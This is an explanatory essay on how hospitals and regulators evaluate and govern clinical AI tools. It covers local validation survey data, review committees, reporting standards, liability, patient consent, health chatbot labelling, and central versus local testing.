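NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments are worth using, assessed AI for chest X-rays of patients with suspected lung cancer. It found too little evidence and recommended that the NHS use such software only in research or with money from outside its core budget, according to the draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals*. Some centres were already using it. The college warns hospitals that the mark a product needs for sale in Britain does not show that it is clinically effective or worth its cost.

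### How a hospital committee can review a tool

Ngwu sets out a review process for AI that reads heart tests. It is a proposal rather than a record of one hospital's practice, but it is detailed enough to show what a committee has to decide. For the electrocardiogram software, the steps are roughly these:

1. A clinical lead, an expert in the measurement and a statistical team define the patients, the decision and what may follow from a flag.
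2. They check that the hospital's machines and data links work with the model, then test a locked version on local or similar patients. They measure calibration, results by subgroup and the number of scans needed per confirmed case.
3. They write a report giving the approved population, model version, threshold, uncertainty and remaining limitations.
4. An oversight group authorises the use, lists prohibited uses and names a clinical owner. Its members cover clinical care, data science, safety, privacy and law, with patients involved where the use warrants it.
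5. The clinical team writes and tests a plan for who receives each flag, what they do next and how they record disagreement.
6. The owner monitors results, and the hospital reassesses the software after any important change in it, the machines or the patients.

The process also has stop rules. The hospital should not start if the model is badly calibrated for the hospital's patients, if serious risks to a subgroup remain unresolved, or if a flag would not lead to a justifiable action. It should wait if it lacks the capacity to do the scans. Once the software is in use, someone must have the information and authority to suspend it.

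Ngwu gives no figures for "material" deterioration or "unacceptable" disparities, so the committee has to set them. It should do so before the results arrive, because a hospital that has already paid for a tool has an interest in finding that it works.

A hospital also has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the leaders who buy and monitor AI have the most direct influence over whether it widens disparities. The paper provides sample contract clauses and a pre-purchase checklist. Such clauses matter more now that the federal duty to disclose how makers validated their tools is about to end.

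### How many hospitals test on their own data

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest national figures on local testing, from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, such as sepsis scores, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had tested for bias. Smaller shares had tested all or most of their models.

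| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested most models for accuracy | Tested most models for bias | Monitored most models after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the leading supplier of health records | 80% | 64% | 63% |
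| Using another supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals test predictive AI much less than hospitals in a system do, but they are also less likely to use it (37% compared with 86%). Together, the usage and testing rates imply that about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system hospitals used predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy. Help aimed only at independent hospitals would therefore miss most of these hospitals.

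The figures probably overstate how much hospitals test their models. One person answered for each hospital, only about half of hospitals responded, and 15% of those using predictive AI didn't know how many of their models had been tested for accuracy. A hospital could also answer yes because another hospital in its system, with different patients and machines, had done the test.

A health system's testing of an AI product can also be cursory. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026) reports a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, in which 92% said they evaluated outside companies' AI before using it, but only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks.

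Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations. The share using tools built into the health record rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The study does not cover testing, so it gives no basis for assuming that testing kept pace.

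The earlier figures give some reason for doubt. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that among hospitals that had not tested or monitored most of their predictive models in any of the three ways, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024. Hospitals that did all three were as likely to be planning to start within a year as to have started, which may mean that careful hospitals waited. But a hospital that is good at testing a sepsis score may not know how to test a program that writes notes.

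### Who should carry the work

The American Hospital Association, hospitals' main trade body, argues in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (1 December 2025) that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products, because hospitals often can't examine a model's workings well enough to find its flaws. It wants standards that would require vendors to measure performance, investigate when it crosses set thresholds and tell users the results. The association adds that many rural hospitals lack the staff for governance and monitoring, and suggests offering them training, technical help and possibly grants.

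The argument about staff is strong, but the letter also asks the FDA to exempt decision support that falls outside the legal definition of a device. Doctors are supposed to be able to review the basis for such software's advice, but if hospitals can't see a model's flaws, busy doctors may not see them either. No regulator reviews this software before sale, and under the exemption, monitoring it afterwards would not be required.

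The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies, give hospitals more of the work. Their September 2025 guidance covers seven subjects, including governance, monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. Hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool, whether they can validate it locally and how they checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), which summarises the guidance, also lists testing on local data and regular audits for bias. The Joint Commission and CHAI describe the document as initial and high-level, and hospitals don't have to follow it.

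In June 2026 the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certificate for hospitals that have suitable governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff training. The certificate does not assess individual products or whether a use is appropriate (Hooper Lundy, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*, 2026). A certified hospital should be better able to notice a poor tool, but a patient can't infer from the certificate that its tools are good.

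### Reporting standards and acceptance tests

Researchers have agreed on what published studies of medical AI should contain. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that build or test prediction models. Researchers should report details such as who the patients were, how they handled missing data and how well the model performed. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care, for which researchers should report how people used the system and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, for which researchers should report the version tested, how staff handled poor inputs and what staff did with the outputs.

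A completely reported study can still provide inadequate evidence. A paper could follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly while describing a test on 30 positive films from one hospital, and readers would see why that test can't justify using the tool without supervision. Lekadir and colleagues make the related point that such standards promote full reporting but do not set out good practice for developing and using AI.

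Their own guideline, FUTURE-AI, tries to fill that gap with 30 practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Its requirements are stricter for tools intended for patients than for early research. But it sets no general pass mark, partly because the panel, drawn from 50 countries, could agree more easily on what to examine than on how good the result must be. Recommendations that prescribed specific methods drew the most criticism, and the organisers dropped them. Experts also disagreed about whether to recommend clinical evaluation at many centres or locally.

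Professional colleges can be more specific because each deals with one kind of work. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft has hospitals record how well their current service performs, including how many cancers radiologists miss, and discuss what level of performance is acceptable in their setting. They then test the tool's sensitivity on patients known to have the disease and its specificity on a representative group without it. For a tool that assists radiologists, the relevant measure is the radiologists' accuracy with and without the tool. Hospitals should adopt the tool only if they have confirmed its claimed accuracy and its clinical effect is large enough to justify using it.

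The college still lets each hospital set the number. This is reasonable where services differ, as with the rural clinic that has no radiologist, but two similar hospitals could choose different standards simply because their committees had different members.

### The doctor who follows or overrides a tool

In the United States and England, a doctor is generally liable for negligence if her care falls below the standard of a competent doctor and this harms the patient. Neither following an AI tool nor overriding it is a defence in itself. The test is whether a competent doctor could have acted the same way on the information available.

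This tends to favour usual care. If a doctor gives an unusual dose because a tool recommended it and the result is bad, she may have to defend both the dose and her trust in the software. If she gives the usual dose, she is safer even if the tool was right. A cautious doctor will therefore follow advice that confirms what she already planned, where the tool adds least. The incentive could reverse if most doctors came to rely on a tool, since ignoring its warnings might then count as poor care.

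Only 32% of the fictional X-ray tool's flags are correct, so a flag is a good reason to look at the film again, but not to start treatment. A radiologist who looks again, disagrees and records why has a reasonable defence even if the finding was there, but one who dismisses the flag without looking does not. The hospital may also be liable if it installed the tool carelessly, and the maker if the product was defective, though it is unclear how courts will divide responsibility among them.

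A doctor can check whether the patient is one the tool is meant for, whether the input is right and whether the output fits her other findings, but she can't check the tool's error rate from her own experience. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, and she sees 20 patients a year with the finding it is meant to detect. She should expect five misses instead of two, but there is a 41% chance of four or fewer, which would not be surprising from a tool working normally. She will also never hear about some of the misses. Ten such doctors who pooled their cases would expect 50 misses instead of 20, a difference that is hard to overlook. It is therefore unfair to make individual doctors responsible for discovering that a tool has deteriorated, even if each remains responsible for what she does with its output.

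### What patients should be told and whether they must agree

British doctors have to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and about reasonable alternatives. Some American states use a similar test, while others base the duty on what doctors customarily disclose. Neither approach settles when a doctor must mention AI.

The test of significance produces sensible results for the X-ray tool. If a radiologist reads every film and the tool only prompts her to look again, most patients would probably not see its use as a reason to choose differently. If nobody reads the films the tool clears, many patients would want to know that, especially if they could ask for a radiologist instead.

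An argument against asking for separate consent is that hospitals already use a great deal of software without it, such as in laboratory machines, and one more form would inform hardly anyone. The best reply is that a patient may object to a machine making the decision, and evidence of its accuracy would not address that objection. Hospitals could respect the objection with little difficulty by telling patients and letting them opt out where an alternative exists. Where none exists, as in a clinic without a radiologist, a signed consent form shows little more than that the patient wanted some care.

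Consent also can't make up for missing evidence. A hospital that doesn't know how often a tool fails can't tell patients what risk they are accepting. It can tell them it doesn't know, but it is then asking them to take part in something close to an experiment and should give them the protections that research participants get.

Evidence about what patients want to know is limited. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which information about performance, regulatory approval and oversight by a clinician could increase people's trust in a tool and their intention to use it. This shows that the information affects people, but not that it helps them choose better, because useful information about a bad tool should lower trust. Patients also need to be able to understand the information. In a 2022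 study the paper cites, 24 of 27 privacy policies for mental health apps required at least a college education to understand.

### Health chatbots offered directly to the public

When someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain, no regulator has reviewed it for that purpose, no hospital has chosen it and no doctor checks the answer. The developer alone decides how much testing is enough, and sometimes writes the test as well, as OpenAI did with HealthBench. The patient is the only other judge and usually has the least information. By contrast, 32% of US hospitals offered patients a chatbot in 2025, according to Richwine and colleagues, and a hospital committee could have reviewed those.

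Moon and colleagues cite figures that 33% of teenagers use AI companions for social interaction and 12% for emotional or mental health support. They propose an eight-section label for AI mental health products, with main text simple enough for a child of about 12. It would list whether the product is suitable in a crisis or for someone with a serious mental illness, which groups were missing from its development, and what clinical evidence exists. If nobody has studied the product, the label should include that fact.

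The label would be voluntary, and Moon and colleagues concede that some developers may be unwilling to publish unfavourable facts. They expect openness to earn trust and customers, but that works only if users can tell an honest label from a vague one, which is hard unless someone checks the claims. The maker of a general chatbot can also leave the label off by saying that it doesn't sell a mental health product. No one has yet tested whether the label helps people decide. The label would be more useful if a public body required it for any chatbot that many people use for health advice, whatever its maker says it is for.

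### Central and local judgement

One reason to judge products centrally is that small hospitals see too few cases to test them well. A hospital that sees 20 positive films a year would need about seven years to collect the 139 needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity. A national laboratory could collect them once, test every product on them and repeat the test after each update. Central testing also avoids having thousands of committees examine the same product, and protects patients whose hospital has no committee.

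The evidence for local judgement is equally good. Michigan and Emory could not have shared one centrally set sepsis threshold, and the Toronto kidney model failed mainly because of a change in image format. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends shared test images only if they exactly match the images the tool will process in use, and no national collection can do that for every hospital's machines.

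Defenders of central testing can fairly reply that small hospitals can't produce precise local estimates of a model's performance, but detecting gross faults takes far fewer patients. The kidney model labelled every kidney as obstructed. If it had correctly cleared 80% of normal kidneys, the chance of it flagging ten normal ones in a row would have been about one in ten million, so ten normal kidneys would have been enough to reveal the fault. A small hospital can run a test of that size, but it would need pooled results or an outside laboratory to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

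Makers could do the central testing themselves. They know the product best and can correct it, but they also profit from a good result. Independent laboratories would remove some of that conflict, but they need recent data with confirmed diagnoses, which hospitals may be reluctant to share. They also need funding. If makers choose and pay the laboratory, a lenient one may attract more business. A levy on all makers, with a public body assigning the laboratory, would reduce that temptation. Someone must also be accountable for wrong results. Laboratories that publish their methods and every product's results, including failures, would at least let others find their mistakes.

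McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) suggest that both sides concentrate too much on the model. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, they argue for judging the "intervention ensemble", meaning the model together with the knowledge, practices and procedures that make it beneficial. Alex John London, who opposed requiring explanations of AI, is a co-author. The paper compares a model to a drug, which can help, do nothing or kill depending on the dose, the schedule and the patient. The equivalent information for a model includes its use, its task, the performance required, results across groups, the conditions in which it works and a plan for monitoring it.

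Their main example is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. Its makers set minimums of 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity in advance, and a large study confirmed its accuracy. But the study did not test whether patients kept more of their sight. That depends partly on whether those with a positive result see a specialist, so even an accurate tool could help very few patients at a clinic with a two-year waiting list.

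Researchers testing a drug look for the range of conditions in which it works, and a hospital only has to show that it falls within that range. The same approach could allow evidence about an AI model from one hospital to apply to another, even though no two hospitals have the same ensemble. The argument is weaker for AI, because a dose is a single number while the conditions that affect a model include things nobody thinks to list, such as whether an image is a JPEG.

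The Royal College of Radiologists would let one trial's result count for other products. If a trial showed that immediate AI reading shortened the time to a cancer diagnosis, hospitals could use any product at least as accurate as the one tested. This would greatly reduce the number of trials, and the result plausibly carries over when the new product does the same job in the same way. But McCradden and colleagues' view is a reason for caution. A more accurate product that takes ten minutes instead of one, or appears on a screen that staff rarely open, might not shorten the wait. The hospital would have to measure the wait again to find out.
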